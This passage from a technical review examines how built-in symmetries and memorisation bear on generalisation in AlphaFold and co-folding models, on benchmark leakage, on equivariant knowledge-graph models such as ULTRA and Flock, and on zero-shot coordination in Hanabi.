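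Vadgama and colleagues cite Moskalev and colleagues (2023), who showed that learned symmetries can be unreliable and degrade quickly outside the training distribution. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Perin and Deny (2024), which found that networks have fundamental difficulty learning a symmetry when the orbits of different classes are sparse or poorly separated. Random rotations can fill in the orbit of a known structure, but not the orbits of kinds of molecules that are missing from the data.

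More recent results depend on which rotations the copies cover. In Rygiel and colleagues' work on cars, a network trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees failed on rotations of up to 60 degrees. When the copies covered all rotations, the error of Wang's augmented network was nearly the same across orientations, though the test scenes were of the same kind as the training scenes.

To test AlphaFold 3's equivariance directly, one could keep the trunk's features fixed and give the diffusion module a noisy structure and a rotated copy of it. The equivariance error is the difference between the two outputs after the second is rotated back. Repeating the test with molecules less and less like the training data would show whether this error grows. As with AlphaFold 2, the usual accuracy scores would not measure this error directly.

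A moderate error of this kind would probably do little harm in normal use, because the user supplies no orientation and the starting noise is random. If some orientations of the noise led to worse shapes, a few of the 25 candidates would be worse, and the ranking might discard them.

### Accuracy and assurance

More symmetric models are not always more accurate. In another part of their study, Ramlaoui and colleagues compared nine ways of moving catalyst structures to a standard pose. The most accurate method had an average error of 580 meV, but rotating the input changed its predictions by about 100 meV. For one of the most symmetric methods, rotation changed the predictions by only 5 meV, but the average error was 605 meV, the highest of the nine. The first method is better for screening many catalysts in the dataset's orientations, while the second is preferable if the prediction must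 not depend on the structure's orientation.

The benchmark results of AlphaFold 3, SimpleFold and Pearl and the scaling curves all measure accuracy. They can justify choosing one network over another for inputs like those tested, but a better training method could change the ranking. Even the steepest curve in the force-field study shows average error on held-out molecules from the same collection, so it does not guarantee accuracy on a new kind of molecule.

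A proof of equivariance guarantees how a network handles rotated inputs, and that guarantee would hold even if an ordinary network became more accurate at every compute budget. A measured equivariance error gives weaker assurance, and only for inputs similar to those tested. AlphaFold 3 can have only this weaker assurance, and someone would have to repeat the measurement for each new class of molecules. AlphaFold 2's structure module needs no such check, but biologists who enter only a sequence never relied on its guarantee, so they lost very little when DeepMind dropped it.

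## What AlphaFold's accuracy on new proteins rests on

Rotating or translating a protein does not turn it into a different protein, so AlphaFold 2's built-in symmetry guarantees nothing about its accuracy on a new sequence. Something else must explain why it accurately predicts the structures of many new proteins.

*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* attributes part of AlphaFold's success to built-in equivariance, because the network doesn't have to learn about rotation and training can focus on folding. This may help explain why training went well, although the 2021 ablations did not isolate the effect. It does not explain why AlphaFold should predict the right shape for an unfamiliar sequence.

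AlphaFold's accuracy on new proteins has four other possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Alignments of related sequences may contain clues that mean the same thing in every protein family. Known structures may cover most of the folds in nature, so that few proteins are really new. The network may have learned a general score for how plausible a structure is. Or it may have memorised structures, which it reproduces for related sequences.

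These explanations imply different limits on AlphaFold's accuracy. If accuracy depends mainly on alignments, predictions should get worse for proteins with few known relatives. If it depends mainly on coverage, they should get worse for new folds. A general score should work even for a protein with two shapes. Memorization should fail wherever the correct structure differs from the memorized one.

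### Blind tests and evolutionary clues

Because CASP uses unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2's success there in 2020 cannot come from having trained on those structures. But a CASP protein may have relatives in the Protein Data Bank, and a network could do well by adapting a relative's structure from its training data.

The result has been replicated. *OpenProteinSet* describes a test on 90 protein domains from the following round, CASP15. AlphaFold 2 had an average GDT score of 74.6 out of 100, and OpenFold, an open-source reproduction trained from scratch, had 73.8. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either average. However, the replication is only partly independent, because OpenFold's developers used AlphaFold 2's network to predict some of the structures in its training set.

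Alignments can explain transfer to a protein without known structural relatives. Positions that vary together in an alignment probably touch in the folded protein. This is a regularity that many protein families share, not a symmetry. Inferring a contact this way requires sequences from the family but no structure, so a network that has learned to do it on some families can do it on a new one.

The evidence fits this explanation well. Jumper and colleagues found that reliable predictions need an alignment of about 32 sequences or more, and that accuracy fell when they removed two large sequence databases. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, 2026) also credit evolutionary signals from billions of sequences for AlphaFold 2's success on difficult proteins with no similar structure in the archive. They add that AlphaFold 2 does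 worse on orphan proteins, which lack such signals.

### Training without whole kinds of fold

*OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) tested how much coverage matters by retraining AlphaFold 2 on random subsets of the roughly 130,000 protein chains in the full training set. This required new training code, because DeepMind had released the trained network but not the code for training it. In the initial phase of training, the network reached nearly the same accuracy with 10,000 chains, less than 8% of the total, as with all of them.

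Ahdritz and colleagues also left whole groups of protein folds out of the training data. Most proteins combine helices, in which the chain coils, with sheets, in which stretches of the chain lie side by side. In the most severe runs, the researchers removed almost all examples of either helices or sheets, and they still describe the network as "remarkably robust" at generalising.

These retraining results are strong evidence against the idea that AlphaFold 2 must have seen a fold in order to predict it. The range of folds in the training data may still matter, because a random sample of 10,000 chains includes most of the common folds, and the training sets meant to exclude helices or sheets still contained a few. The retrained networks also received alignments for the test proteins, so they had evolutionary information about those proteins even where they had seen no similar structures.

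### From single chains to complexes

AlphaFold 2 was trained on single chains, but users soon applied it to complexes of several chains. Some entered two chains as one, with a large jump in the residue numbers between them. The network treats all separations above 32 residues alike, so it processes the second chain as a distant part of the first. Users have also docked short peptides to proteins by joining the two with a flexible linker. According to *AF3Complex yields improved structural predictions of protein complexes*, a derivative of AlphaFold 2 called AF2Complex outperformed the specialised AlphaFold-Multimer.

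This comes closer to zero-shot transfer to a new task than anything else AlphaFold 2 has done. The best explanation is that the task resembled predicting the structure of a single chain. Two chains hold together through the same kinds of contact as two parts of one chain, and these contacts can leave the same patterns in an alignment.

Chemists can also run a separate docking program on a predicted structure to search for molecules that might bind to it. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* recounts that tests on known complexes had suggested AlphaFold 2's structures were worse for docking than experimental ones. But when researchers searched for new binding molecules and tested them in the laboratory, both kinds of structure yielded hits of similar number and quality. The docking program supplied the knowledge of how molecules bind,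 so AlphaFold 2 was still doing the task it was trained for.

### A learned score for structures

Most natural proteins fold into the shape with the lowest free energy. A network that had learned to approximate this energy could identify a good structure for any sequence, including one from a family absent from its training data. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 does this. On their account, the alignment guides the network to roughly the right shape, which the learned energy function then refines. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) notes that such a function would matter most for predicting structures from a single sequence, where there is no alignment.

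To test whether AlphaFold had learned an energy function, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave the trained network candidate structures as templates, without an alignment, and used its confidence as a score. The method picked out the experimentally correct structures from diverse candidates for 283 proteins. A learned energy function would produce this result, but memorization of the correct structures might too. Proteins with two stable shapes can help distinguish these explanations, because both shapes must have low energy.

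### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins change part of their structure completely, for example from helices to a sheet, often when they bind to something. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues collected 92 of them in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024). Experimenters had published both shapes of each protein before the study's version of AlphaFold 2 finished training, so it had probably trained on both.

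Chakravarty and colleagues generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold 2, with AlphaFold 3 and with two methods that vary the alignment to produce alternative shapes. Together, the methods found both shapes for 32 of the 92 proteins (35%). The best single method, AF-cluster, which runs AlphaFold 2 on small groups of similar sequences, found both for 18, and AlphaFold 3 found both for 7.

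A lack of evolutionary signals explains only some of the failures. For 56 of the proteins, another program had found signals for both shapes in the alignments, but AlphaFold 2 missed one shape in 35 of these cases. Its confidence scores didn't help identify correct predictions. About 30% of AF-cluster's predictions matched neither known shape, and this rose to nearly 70% among its most confident predictions. When Chakravarty and colleagues used Roney and Ovchinnikov's method to choose the lower-energy shape of each protein, it was right half the time, no better than chance.

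They then tried seven proteins whose second structure could not have been in AlphaFold's training data, and generated about 280,000 more predictions. These succeeded for only one protein. Five of the seven were distant relatives of RfaH, a bacterial protein with a section that switches between helices and a sheet, and the success was the relative whose switching section most resembled RfaH's. Another of the seven, BCCIPα, shares 80% of its sequence with a protein called BCCIPβ but has a completely different structure. More than half of AF-cluster's predictions gave it BCCIPβ's structure.

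In a further experiment, Chakravarty and colleagues tested directly for memorization. They gave the network only the switching section of RfaH, with no alignment to provide evolutionary clues and no recycling, so it had only one pass to form a structure. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices, the shape the section takes within the whole protein, which was probably in the training data. On its own, the section folds into a sheet.

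#### How far the result reaches

Retraining AlphaFold 2 gives similar results. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé trained on only one shape of each protein. CFold correctly predicted 57% of the shapes left out of training, mostly where the change was small or moderate. When Schafer and Porter (2025) used CFold to study fold-switching proteins in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, it systematically failed. The model therefore transfers quite often to a slightly different shape, but rarely to a different fold of the same sequence.

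The experiments show that memory drives some predictions, but not that it drives most of them, and Ahdritz and colleagues' results would be hard to explain if it did. Seven proteins are a small sample, and BCCIPα may adopt the predicted structure when it isn't bound to its partner. A later method, AFSample2, found the missing shape of one of the seven. Fold switchers are also unusually hard for AlphaFold 2, which learned to return one structure per sequence.

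The dispute over the learned score is also unsettled. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* argues for pattern recognition and cites work that argues against it. The network could have learned what folded proteins generally look like, which would fit both sets of results because that is enough to reject bad candidates but not to choose between two good ones.

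### Small molecules and familiar poses

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. A drug-like ligand has no evolutionary history, so an alignment can't be used to infer which of its atoms touch the protein. Ligands are harder to predict, as we would expect if alignments explain much of AlphaFold 2's transfer.

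Škrinjar and colleagues built the Runs N' Poses benchmark to measure this. It contains 2,600 complexes that became public after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they compared (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1). For each complex, they searched the older structures for the most similar one, using

similarity = pocket coverage × overlap of the ligands.

The similarity between two complexes is the product of pocket coverage and ligand overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100. Pocket coverage is the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common. Ligand overlap measures how well the ligands match in shape and in the placement of chemical features. If an older complex shares 90% of the pocket but its ligand overlap is half the maximum, the similarity is 45. A prediction succeeds if the ligand is within 2 ångströms of its true position and its contacts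 with the protein are accurate.

All four models succeeded far more often on complexes that resembled their training data. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand poses, where a pose is a ligand's position and shape in the pocket. Several checks support them:

- The unfamiliar complexes are not harder in themselves. A conventional docking program did about equally well at every level of similarity when it started from the true shape of the protein and its pocket.
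- The protein is rarely the problem. For each model, at least 90% of predictions had an accurately shaped pocket. Even among complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40, the average test protein shared more than 60% of its sequence with its closest match.
- Copying works almost as well where similarity is high. A simple program that transplanted the ligand pose from the closest training complex came near AlphaFold 3's success rate, especially when only the ligand's position counted.
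- Many successes at low similarity involved common molecules, such as relatives of amino acids, which occur in many different pockets in the training data.

More data of the same kind did not fix the problem. Boltz-2 was trained on structures up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries. As a result, more of the test complexes resembled structures in the training data, but at a given level of similarity Boltz-2 was not discernibly better than Boltz-1.

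### When the pocket changes and the answer does not

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered familiar complexes instead of looking for unfamiliar ones. In CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the molecule ATP, they changed every amino acid that touches ATP. One version replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly all the attraction to ATP. Another used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and push ATP out.

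AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all left ATP in essentially the same place in the glycine version. In the phenylalanine version, some of them shifted it, but all still tended to place it in the old pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but the enzyme MEK1 with its inhibitor was not. Three of the four models still kept that inhibitor in nearly its original pose in every version.

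Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets in 285 complexes from a standard collection, testing only AlphaFold 3. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in place after the pocket was gone. This was common even when the model's confidence was high. Among complexes with confidence above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands correctly in the intact pockets and still placed 42% to 52% in the original position after the changes.

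Nobody has determined the structures of these altered proteins, so the expected answers come from chemical reasoning. The glycine test is more debatable because it leaves a space where the ligand still fits, and a co-folding model must put the ligand somewhere. The phenylalanine test avoids this objection because two groups of atoms cannot occupy the same space.

The models behave as if replacing the pocket's amino acids were a symmetry of the task. This invariance is incorrect, like giving a 6 and a 9 the same label, but the models learned it from data rather than having it built in. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* also uses the word "invariance" for how protein predictors respond to disruptive mutations. The training data may encourage the error, because the Protein Data Bank has no structures of complexes that fail to form.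 Adding rotational symmetry would not correct it, because the mutated protein is not a rotated copy of the original.

### Scores in 2026

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced IsoDDE in February 2026. The system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. The last two rows of the table below show the figures from the company's technical report, as given in the trade article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

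The other rows come from *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026). The paper's method, SoupFold, combines the internal pair representations of several co-folding models without retraining them. FoldBench is a broader benchmark that does not select for unfamiliar cases in this way. All numbers are success rates in percent.

| System | Runs N' Poses, low similarity | FoldBench, protein and ligand | FoldBench, antibody and target |
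|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9 | 61.2 | 52.4 |
| Protenix | 21.1 | 62.7 | 47.7 |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8 | 64.3 | 52.4 |
| OpenDDE | 15.6 | 55.3 | 59.4 |
| SoupFold with ESMFold2 | 28.9 | 67.7 | 62.9 |
| AlphaFold 3, Isomorphic's test | 23.3 | 64.9 | 47.9 |
| IsoDDE, Isomorphic's test | 50.0 | 76.0 | 75.6 |

The two sources report different scores for AlphaFold 3, so small differences between a score from one and a score from the other mean little. The low-similarity scores in the first five rows match whole numbers of successes out of 90. If there were 90 cases, AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 would differ by only one. IsoDDE's lead is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

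Progress on one kind of new case doesn't guarantee progress on another. OpenDDE beats AlphaFold 3 on antibodies but does much worse on unfamiliar ligands. According to *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), it matches IsoDDE's reported accuracy on several benchmarks. Its developers concentrated on interactions between proteins and do not claim to have optimised it for ligands. They saw little correlation between the two abilities in early tests.

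IsoDDE has also located a binding site on the protein cereblon, which experimenters had only recently discovered, from the protein's sequence alone. But nobody outside the company knows why the system generalises better. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi infers from its results on unfamiliar molecules that Isomorphic must have done something quite new. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that the company had sought access to private structures from industry, and outsiders can't judge what effect those had. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is finding large gains with public data.

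The benchmark's similarity bins compare each complex with public structures up to September 2021. If a system has trained on other structures, some of them may resemble complexes in the least familiar bin, and its score there may not measure performance on unfamiliar complexes. Isomorphic describes the test complexes as highly dissimilar to IsoDDE's training data, but outsiders cannot check this. They also cannot tell whether IsoDDE has any built-in symmetry, so its success is not evidence for or against the symmetry argument.

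### How to test for transfer

Testing a model on rotated structures shows whether it respects rotational symmetry, but not how accurate it is on unfamiliar proteins or ligands. Rotating every structure in Runs N' Poses a thousand times would produce 2.6 million test cases, but an exactly equivariant model would have the same success rate on them as on the original 2,600, whether that rate was 20% or 90%. Measuring accuracy on unfamiliar cases requires test structures that differ from the training data in sequence, fold or ligand pose, depending on what the user expects to be new.

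Splitting data at random, as is usual, almost guarantees that some test structures will have close relatives in the training set. The largest cluster of similar complexes in Runs N' Poses consists of 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme with different molecules bound to it. If a developer put a random 20% of this cluster into the test set, about 34 structures would end up there, and 137 close relatives would be in the training set. With the same 20% split, the probability that a test structure with k relatives in the collection has none in the training set is 0.2^k, which is 4% for two relatives and 0.16% for four. To prevent this overlap, the developer has to assign each cluster as a whole to either the training set or the test set.

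*Sequence similarity governs generalizability of de novo deep learning models* shows that a high score can be misleading when data are split at random into training and test sets. On the related problem of predicting which parts of an RNA molecule pair up, the largest network scored about 0.985 out of 1 on such a split. As the title indicates, performance on other RNAs depends on how similar their sequences are to those in the training set.

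#### How leakage inflates a score

Let p be the share of test cases with a close relative in the training data. If a model succeeds at a rate a on these and b on the rest, its overall score is

pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose one model mostly copies, succeeding on 80% of cases with a close relative in the training set and 5% of those without, while another has learned something more general and succeeds on 55% of both. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in the older PoseBusters benchmark have a similarity above 50 to the training set, compared with 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses. If a similarity above 50 counts as a close relative, the copying model would score about 70% on PoseBusters and 61% on Runs N' Poses, while the more general model would score 55% on each.

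| Test set | Share with a close relative | Copying model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters | 87% | 70% | 55% |
| Runs N' Poses, all cases | 75% | 61% | 55% |
| Cases without a close relative | 0% | 5% | 55% |

The copying model scores higher on both full benchmarks, and its lead is larger on the benchmark with more leakage. A chemist who chose it for its 70% score and then used it on a new kind of molecule would succeed one time in twenty.

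Averages also hide real improvements. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark, has 2,073 complexes after those with very common ligands are removed, and only 76 are in the least familiar bin. Raising the success rate in that bin from 23.3% to 50%, as IsoDDE did relative to AlphaFold 3, would add only one percentage point to the average over all 2,073. Pearl's 85.2% success rate in the earlier comparison was also an average, and Walters points out in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that Pearl still performs poorly on complexes unlike its training data.

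#### Choosing the right kind of difference

Testing only on structures newer than the training data is better than a random split, but most new structures resemble old ones. A structure's date can also be ambiguous, because experimenters often deposit a structure months before the archive releases it. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 complexes, more than a fifth of the total, from the Runs N' Poses benchmark because they were deposited by the cutoff date but released later.

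Thresholds on a single property can miss leaks too. Researchers commonly count proteins as different if they share less than 40% of their sequence, but Škrinjar and colleagues found many such pairs with the same fold, pocket and way of binding. Ligands with quite different chemical fingerprints also sometimes had nearly identical poses.

Which kind of similarity matters also depends on the task. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined predictions of how strongly a ligand binds, rather than where. Accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was familiar, while a standard measure of ligand similarity made no significant difference. A benchmark that split training and test data only by ligand would have missed this leak. Checks of physical plausibility also cannot replace a similarity split. Among otherwise successful predictions in Runs N' Poses, the share with valid geometry was 67% for unfamiliar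 complexes and 72% for familiar ones, a difference within the uncertainty.

#### Judging a single prediction

A good benchmark estimates how often a model succeeds on some class of new cases, but a chemist usually wants to know whether to trust one prediction. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) compared ways of deciding which predictions to trust, using seven co-folding models on Runs N' Poses with 25 predictions per complex. When the 25 included both right and wrong predictions, choosing the one with the highest confidence succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random.

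Agreement among the predictions was more informative. Broster and colleagues measure the distance from each predicted pose to its three nearest neighbours among the 25, count anything above 2 ångströms as 2, and take

score = 1 − (average distance) / 2.

The score is 0.9 if every pose is 0.2 ångströms from its three nearest neighbours, and 0 if no pose has a neighbour within 2 ångströms. Given one complex whose top prediction is correct and one whose top prediction is wrong, the score ranks the first higher about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the models' own confidence. It also did better than measures of similarity to the training set, and it can be computed without knowing the true structure.

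Agreement among poses makes them more likely to be correct but doesn't guarantee it, because a model can produce the same wrong pose every time. Even when all 25 poses lay within 0.5 ångströms of one another, an average of 93% were correct.

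## Transfer to new graphs and new partners through relabelling symmetry

Some tasks differ partly by a symmetry, because they use different names for things that fit together in the same way. To a model that ignores the names, a database of employees and a database of books can be the same database with the names permuted. Proteins are different, because no rotation turns one protein into another.

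### Renaming everything in a small graph

A knowledge graph stores facts of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (Ann, works for, Acme). The usual task is link prediction, in which a model uses the known facts to complete a query such as (Ben, lives in, ?). Older models learn a separate list of numbers for every entity and relation, so they cannot process a graph with new entities and relations.

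These two graphs have no entities or relations in common:

| Office graph | Library graph |
|---|---|
| (Ann, works for, Acme) | (chapter 1, part of, book A) |
| (Acme, based in, Oslo) | (book A, written in, French) |
| (Ann, lives in, Oslo) | (chapter 1, has language, French) |
| (Ben, works for, Bolt) | (chapter 2, part of, book B) |
| (Bolt, based in, Rome) | (book B, written in, Welsh) |
| Query: (Ben, lives in, ?) | Query: (chapter 2, has language, ?) |

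Suppose a model looks for two-step paths from the query's entity to a candidate answer. It scores the candidate by counting how often the same two relations, in the same order, link another pair of entities that the query's relation also links. In the office graph, "works for" then "based in" lead from Ben to Rome. The same relations lead from Ann to Oslo, and Ann lives in Oslo, so Rome scores 1. No other entity is two steps from Ben, so the rest score 0.

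In the library graph, following "part of" and then "written in" leads from chapter 2 to Welsh. The same two relations lead from chapter 1 to French, which is chapter 1's language, so Welsh scores 1 and the rest score 0. The model needs no training on books, because its rule does not depend on any particular relation. A real network learns from its training graphs which patterns of this kind are reliable.

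Let φ rename the entities of a graph A and τ its relations. The score s of a possible fact (h, r, t) then satisfies

s((φh, τr, φt), φτA) = s((h, r, t), A).

*Double Equivariance for Inductive Link Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this property double equivariance, because renaming the entities and relations rearranges the table of all scores in the same way. By the orbit-error theorem, such a model is exactly as accurate on a renamed graph as on the original, provided the correct answers are rearranged in the same way.

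Zhou and colleagues argue that the property is necessary when the new graph shares no vocabulary with the training graphs and comes without descriptions, because the pattern of connections is then the only information available. In their example, a model that learns to link Red Bull Racing to its driver Sergio Pérez can also link Google to its employee Jeff Dean, because the surrounding facts are connected in the same way.

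In one test of this idea, models trained on facts from the English DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, were applied to the German DBpedia, which had an entirely new vocabulary. The models had to rank the correct relation among the top 10 of 51 candidates, which random guessing achieves 19.6% of the time. Networks that ignored relation types scored about 19%, while ULTRA, a doubly equivariant model, scored 99.9%. InGram, which starts from random vectors and is therefore symmetric only on average, scored 48.7%. Averaging its output over several random starts, without retraining, raised this to 68.9%. The two databases cover similar topics, which makes this a favourable case for transfer.

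### A graph of relations

Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced ULTRA in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*. ULTRA starts by building a second graph whose nodes are the relations of the original one. An edge connects two relations that share an entity. The edge is head-to-head, head-to-tail, tail-to-head or tail-to-tail, depending on whether the shared entity is the head (first entity) or tail (last entity) in each relation's facts.

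In the office graph, "works for" ends at Acme, where "based in" begins, so a tail-to-head edge connects them. "Works for" and "lives in" both begin at Ann, so a head-to-head edge connects them. "Based in" and "lives in" both end at Oslo, which gives a tail-to-tail edge. The library graph produces the same edges between "part of", "written in" and "has language".

To answer (Ben, lives in, ?), ULTRA marks "lives in" with a vector of ones and every other relation with zeros. A network then passes messages along the edges of the relation graph, giving each relation a vector that describes its place relative to the query. A second network assigns the query relation's vector to Ben, passes messages through the original graph and scores every entity. Training fits the weights of both networks and a vector for each of the four kinds of edge in the relation graph, none of which are specific to a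 named relation.

Galkin and colleagues trained ULTRA on three graphs and measured its mean reciprocal rank on others. A query scores 1 if the correct answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Over 40 graphs, ULTRA averaged 0.395 without further training, compared with 0.344 for the best published models trained on each graph. On one group of 13 mostly larger graphs, it did worse than those models, averaging 0.312 against 0.348.

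Part of ULTRA's lead came from a better network rather than from transfer. On a wider set of 54 graphs, separate copies of ULTRA trained on each graph averaged 0.393, while the single pretrained model averaged 0.366. Training on more than three graphs brought little gain.

The symmetry alone was not enough either. Removing the distinction between the four kinds of edge lowered the average from 0.366 to 0.316. A version that also used a simpler relation network, with no mark on the query's relation, scored 0.199. None of the three versions uses names, so nearly half of the full model's score depended on what it could represent beyond this symmetry.

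### Graphs with features and class labels

In many graphs, the nodes also carry numbers. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, the numbers might describe its words, and the task is to predict its field. Another graph might use the same columns for molecular properties. Finkelshtein, Ceylan and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariance Everywhere All At Once*, derive three requirements for a model that should work on any such graph:

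- Renumbering the nodes should renumber the predictions in the same way.
- Reordering the classes should reorder the predicted classes in the same way.
- Reordering the feature columns should leave the predictions unchanged.

A model that meets these requirements cannot have a fixed meaning built in for each column or class. Finkelshtein and colleagues therefore give it some labelled nodes from the new graph and use it to predict the other labels. Suppose a node with features (1, 0) is red and one with (0, 1) is blue. A node with (0.9, 0.1) is closer to the red one, and swapping the columns does not change that.

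This is zero-shot only in the sense that the network's weights stay fixed. The user still supplies labelled examples for each new graph, and each layer fits a least-squares regression from the graph's features to those labels.

Finkelshtein and colleagues trained two versions of their model on Cora, a single citation network, and tested them on 28 other graphs. The two versions averaged 65.8% and 65.6% accuracy, about the same as the corresponding ordinary networks, which were trained separately on each graph and averaged 65.5% and 65.6%. The differences between these averages are much smaller than the variation between runs, and results on single graphs went both ways, although Finkelshtein and colleagues describe their models as consistently better. The first version beat its ordinary counterpart by 81.4% to 73.9% on a network of computer products, but lost by 61.2% to 74.1% on the Wisconsin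 graph. Matching networks trained on the target graph is still an achievement. The first version's accuracy on unseen graphs also rose steadily as the number of training graphs grew from one to nine.

### What a model loses by ignoring names

Suppose Mia likes Leo and dislikes Zoe. Leo likes Dan and dislikes Eve, while Zoe dislikes Fay and likes Gus. If we swap "likes" with "dislikes", Leo with Zoe, Dan with Fay and Eve with Gus, we get the same set of facts. An equivariant model must therefore treat the two relations identically, as with the perfectly symmetric inputs discussed earlier.

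That is a problem if Mia's allies are the friends of her friends and the enemies of her enemies. Dan and Fay are then allies and Eve and Gus are not, because only the paths from Mia to Dan and Fay use the same relation twice. A network such as ULTRA gives "likes" and "dislikes" the same vector, so it cannot distinguish Dan from Eve. Kim, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flock* that further training on the new graph cannot fix this, because the limitation is in the architecture.

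Their model, Flock, instead follows random walks through the graph and replaces the names on each walk with labels in order of first appearance. The walk from Mia through Leo to Dan becomes 1, α, 2, α, 3, and the walk from Mia through Leo to Eve becomes 1, α, 2, β, 3. A sequence network processes these records, and Flock combines the results for each entity and relation, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. The final prediction is an average over several runs. Any single run may treat equivalent relations differently, but renaming the graph does not change the probabilities of the possible outputs.

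Kim and colleagues built 220 small puzzles in which the relations are interchangeable but the candidate answers are not. Flock solved all of them, while ULTRA and two similar models scored 50%, the same as guessing. The test used the same puzzles as training, so the scores show what the models can represent rather than how well they generalise.

Flock cannot recover the meaning of the words. Asked whom Mia would invite to dinner, an English speaker would choose Leo over Zoe. But the swap turns one answer into the other, so Flock's scores for them have the same distribution. Distinguishing them requires either the names or further facts that break the symmetry.

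On 54 real graphs, Flock's extra expressive power made little difference to its average score for predicting entities without further training. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.391, compared with 0.390 for TRIX, another doubly equivariant model, and 0.366 for ULTRA. But on Metafam, a dataset with deliberately conflicting relations, Flock roughly doubled ULTRA's score. Its average score for predicting relations was 11.2% higher than TRIX's, which Kim and colleagues attribute to processing entities and relations together. Large graphs are a weakness, because covering them takes many long walks.

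### Partners who have never met

Arbitrary names also cause problems when agents have to cooperate. In zero-shot coordination, agents that were trained separately have to work together the first time they meet. The usual training method is self-play, where an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, but copies in another training run may settle on a different one.

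Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, both receive its reward. Otherwise they get nothing. When all ten levers have a reward of 1, two strangers can only guess, so their expected reward is 1/10.

If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, self-play agents still learn to pull a particular lever that pays 1, because that earns them more in training. But the nine levers that pay 1 differ only in their labels, so two separately trained agents choose the same one only one time in nine, and their expected reward is 1/9, or about 0.11. They would have received 0.9 every time if both had chosen the 0.9 lever.

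Other-Play finds this solution by maximising

the average of J(π₁, gπ₂) over all symmetries g,

where J is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and gπ₂ is the second strategy with its labels permuted. In practice, the program shuffles each agent's labels separately in every training game. Suppose both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise choose one of the nine. The average reward is then

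0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This is 0.11 at p = 0, about 0.25 at p = 1/2 and 0.9 at p = 1. The curve bends upwards, so its maximum is at one of the ends, in this case p = 1.

#### Colours in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell each other which cards have a certain colour or number, and try to build five stacks, one per colour, in numerical order, for up to 25 points. The rules stay the same under any permutation of the five colours, so the game has 5! = 120 colour symmetries. A self-play agent can break this symmetry, for example by using a hint about one particular colour to mean "discard your first card".

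In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built the symmetry into the agent instead. An equivariant strategy satisfies π(ga | gτ) = π(a | τ), where τ is what the agent has seen and done so far and a is its next action. Swapping colours in the game therefore swaps them in the agent's hints in the same way. They did this by group averaging, which also works on already trained agents. To save computation, they used groups of 5 or 10 colour permutations rather than all 120.

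The table gives average scores for agents paired with themselves (self-play) and with separately trained agents of the same type (cross-play). The last column shows cross-play scores after averaging over ten permutations.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.15 | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 16.48 |
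| Off-belief learning | 24.20 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

SAD is a self-play method designed for high scores in games like Hanabi. Other-Play raised its cross-play score by almost 13 points, and exact equivariance added about one more. But the best method in the table, off-belief learning, does not depend on colour symmetry. It trains agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference strategy had made them, which discourages secret conventions. Hu and colleagues also reached a cross-play score of 17.65 without Other-Play by training SAD agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, and 22.07 by combining this training with Other-Play.

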